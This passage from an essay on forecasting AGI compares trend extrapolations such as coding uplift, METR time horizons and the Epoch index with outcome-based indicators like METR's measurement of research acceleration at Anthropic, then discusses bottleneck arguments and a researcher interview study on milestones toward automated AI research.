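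By August the group doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20:

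months to go = 5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21

This gives a date of spring 2028. If the threshold were 32 instead of 20, the date would be only three or four months later, so an error in the requirement changes the date less here than an error in the required horizon.

The similar dates from all three methods are weaker evidence than they seem, although Kokotajlo took them as a reason for more confidence. The forecasters chose the inputs themselves and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. All three methods also extrapolate current trends, so they would all be wrong if a missing capability stopped progress. Brendan Halstead made some allowance for this when he lowered the model's estimate of the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly because of unknown obstacles. This has the same effect as adding an unlisted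 requirement that machines have an 86% chance of meeting.

### Following a broad trend

A forecaster can avoid listing requirements by extrapolating a general measure of progress. *An Alternative Way to Forecast AGI* (shash42, 2025) argues against this and in favour of counting down the missing capabilities. It holds that progress comes when researchers overcome one obstacle after another. Each breakthrough produces a sudden jump in benchmark scores, but the size of the jump is little help in predicting when the next one will come. This is a good reason to keep some kind of list, but it doesn't settle what should be on it.

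METR's time horizon is the most influential of these trends. On the original chart, it doubled about every four months (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The tasks behind the chart mostly took people eight hours or less, and models were becoming too capable for them (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

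To predict a date for AGI from this trend, a forecaster has to assume that progress on the measured tasks carries over to everything else AGI must do, though not necessarily in full. If the horizon for some other kind of work is always a twentieth as long, that work lags by 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a gap of about this size within software engineering alone. On programming tasks whose results are easy to check, the horizon at 50% reliability seemed to be around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, rather than the four times the writer had expected.

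A constant lag between benchmark results and real work would only delay the forecast, but a growing lag would make it unreliable. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the lag is growing, based on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He says the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is a short period, and a company may give its models messier work as they improve, which would hold down the measured horizon. Still, work inside a company is closer to what AGI would have to do than automatically graded tasks are.

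The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. AI Futures Project put the leading score at 161 in August 2026, rising by about 15 points a year. At that rate, assuming that AGI requires a score 15 points higher makes its predicted arrival a year later, and nobody knows what score it requires. Forecasters must also assume that a model with a high enough score would have any required abilities that the benchmarks don't measure. For example, most benchmarks can be finished in one session, so the index could keep rising even if models retained nothing from one week to the next.

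### Watching for an outcome

Another approach is to forecast a result, such as the automation of AI research, rather than the abilities behind it. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, consider such automation the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, they suggest that governments drop the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research or independently completes software projects lasting several weeks.

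The best measurement so far comes from METR. From August to October 2026, four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives their main estimates:

- Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.
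- The use of AI in research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and faster growth in computing power was not the cause.
- Staff still used the models mainly as assistants, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

METR warned that its measure covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also thought progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

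The estimate had a large effect on forecasts. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Such a researcher is roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them, including Kokotajlo, now thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that the forecast should move earlier but puts the chance of arrival in 2027 at a little under 50%.

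Outcome forecasts still depend on which abilities are required. An automated researcher must be able to do everything research needs, so the forecaster must either list those abilities or assume that the measured speed-up already reflects them. To get from there to AGI, the forecaster must also assume that automated researchers will soon develop the abilities that are still missing. This is plausible for abilities that depend on better algorithms, but less so for those that depend on slow experience, such as handling patients or running a factory, because a faster researcher would still have to wait for data.

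The outcome can also be hard to recognise. One reader of the April update pointed out that no company will ever face a choice between dismissing all its engineers and giving up AI, so nobody could settle a dispute about whether an automated coder had arrived. The forecasters accepted that this was a weakness but said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse.

### Naming the capabilities that matter

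In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose dropping AGI as a target for policy. They expect no clear point at which AI becomes AGI, because its abilities are uneven. For example, AI might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes. They want governments to instead track three capabilities that could cause grave harm: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

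For a government worried about those harms, this is a clear improvement. A system that can help somebody build a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not it can follow a film, so nobody has to decide whether AGI requires that ability. Hendrycks is also the lead author of the test battery that defines AGI by a perfect score in ten domains. That definition is compatible with the strategy, which identifies decisions that shouldn't wait for AGI.

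Each of the three names still covers several requirements. Expert virologists know what to do when an experiment fails and have the manual skill to repeat it. An AI needs only the knowledge if a person in the laboratory does the manual work, but it also needs robots if it has to work alone. A forecaster who doesn't specify which case they mean could be wrong by years in either direction. "Fully autonomous" research is the most demanding of the three and may need most of the abilities that AGI requires, including good judgement about which questions to pursue.

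Companies already classify their models in a similar way. According to therandomarchivist's blog post *2027*, OpenAI gave a new version of Astra a "High" rating for AI self-improvement in November 2026. Such a rating can change how a company handles a model even if no one has settled whether the model is AGI. However, the company writes and applies the criteria itself, so outsiders need to know which abilities the rating assumes.

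### Can one missing capability hold back all the rest?

Critics of fast forecasts often argue that the value of an AI system depends on its weakest necessary ability. If a project has ten steps and a machine can do nine of them instantly, the project still takes as long as the tenth. A formula known as Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, expresses this. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged:

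overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

If the AI does 90% of the work (f = 90%), the overall speed-up can't exceed tenfold, however fast the AI is. Once the AI is very fast at its share, doubling its coding speed would help much less than a small improvement in the remaining 10%.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that judgement may be that last part in AI research. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are harder to train for this kind of work because a computer can't check a research direction the way it can check a proof. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

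The figures from Anthropic fit the same pattern. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, while METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. The formula would give a twofold speedup if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. This is only an illustration, because METR considered the polls very weak evidence and progress also depends on computing power, which faster employees don't create.

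But the same evidence supports the reply to the bottleneck argument. Anthropic's models have uneven abilities and weak judgement, yet AI appears to have nearly doubled the pace of research there. A missing capability limits the value of the others only in work that needs it. Even there, the others keep some value, because people can supply the judgement while the AI does the rest. The resulting research may then remove the bottleneck, which would raise f and, with it, the ceiling. Redwood Research likewise expects faster progress from AI that is useful to researchers at a lower level of general ability.

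It is unclear how much of a bottleneck judgement is. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments. But those tests used questions with checkable answers, while METR's used open-ended ones. Both results could be right if models have learned to predict which experiments will succeed but not to think of ones worth running.

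METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would halt progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic said the material was proprietary and could help competitors, but one sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". METR also needed Anthropic's cooperation to get access.

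AI could change security early for a similar reason. An attacker needs only one method that works, and can leave out whatever the AI does badly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that a system may be a national security concern even if it can't drive a car. The bottleneck argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace people in every job, but important changes could still happen before it does.

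More data from companies could show how much the bottleneck matters. If models keep improving on checkable tasks while the speed-up in research levels off, weakness in some other capability is probably limiting research. If the speed-up keeps growing, either that capability is improving too or research depends on it less than the critics thought.

### What would change researchers' minds?

Most surveys ask experts for a date. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger instead asked 25 researchers which milestones they expected and, often, what evidence would change their minds. They interviewed researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. The interviews were about automating AI research, not AGI itself, so these milestones are mainly indicators that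 AGI is getting closer.

Coding came up most often, in eight cases. A professor wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, because it could then rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks. Marcus and Brundage chose almost the same figure for their bet. A company researcher suggested a 40-hour time horizon and estimated that reaching it might take another five doublings.

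Other participants wanted proof that AI could do research. One would be impressed if AI trained a model with seven billion weights almost unaided, even if it couldn't do so reliably. A doctoral student set a harder test, in which AI proposes a new approach to the later stages of training and shows that it works on a model with about 30 billion weights. The student thought it would be very difficult to teach a model to recognise the few excellent ideas among many mediocre ones, since experts with decades of experience struggle with this.

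The table compares six of the proposed milestones with the evidence available in November 2026.

| Milestone | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 lines of entirely correct code | Within reach for software that is easy to check, judging by Redwood Research's results |
| A time horizon of 40 hours | Probably passed on easily checked software, but much less clear for real research |
| Training a modest model almost unaided | Anthropic's staff still described mostly assisted work |
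| A tenfold productivity gain for AI researchers | Staff polls at Anthropic went as high as 12, but METR estimated that overall progress had only doubled |
| Judging research ideas in an unfamiliar field | Mixed results: strong on checkable questions, weak on philosophical arguments |
| More even abilities across different fields | Not met, since judgement still lags behind coding |

The researcher who proposed the last milestone reasoned that a model with uneven abilities would get stuck wherever it was incompetent, while an evenly capable one could improve itself in every respect. This prediction is a form of the bottleneck argument. Anthropic's acceleration is evidence against the strongest version, because the acceleration began while the models were still uneven, but it doesn't show that an uneven system could keep improving without people.

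Two of the proposed milestones are developments a forecaster could treat as warnings, rather than abilities a general system must have. One participant would watch for companies keeping their most advanced systems to themselves. Anthropic shows some sign of this, since METR's estimate of the acceleration was higher than the company's published figure of 1.7 because METR included models not yet on sale. Another participant would take notice if people could no longer understand how a model works.

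Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and their sample was not random. One author identified the recurring themes alone, so the counts are only a rough guide. The reasons participants gave are more useful. Fifteen distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can easily produce many of both.

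Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. The two groups will therefore respond differently to the same news. At four months per doubling, the five doublings to a 40-hour horizon would have taken until about spring 2027. A researcher who sees a clear path can use that date to check whether progress is on schedule. A researcher who thinks models lack good ideas could reasonably keep the same forecast even if models reached 40 hours early, because the tasks used to measure the horizon seldom require a new idea.
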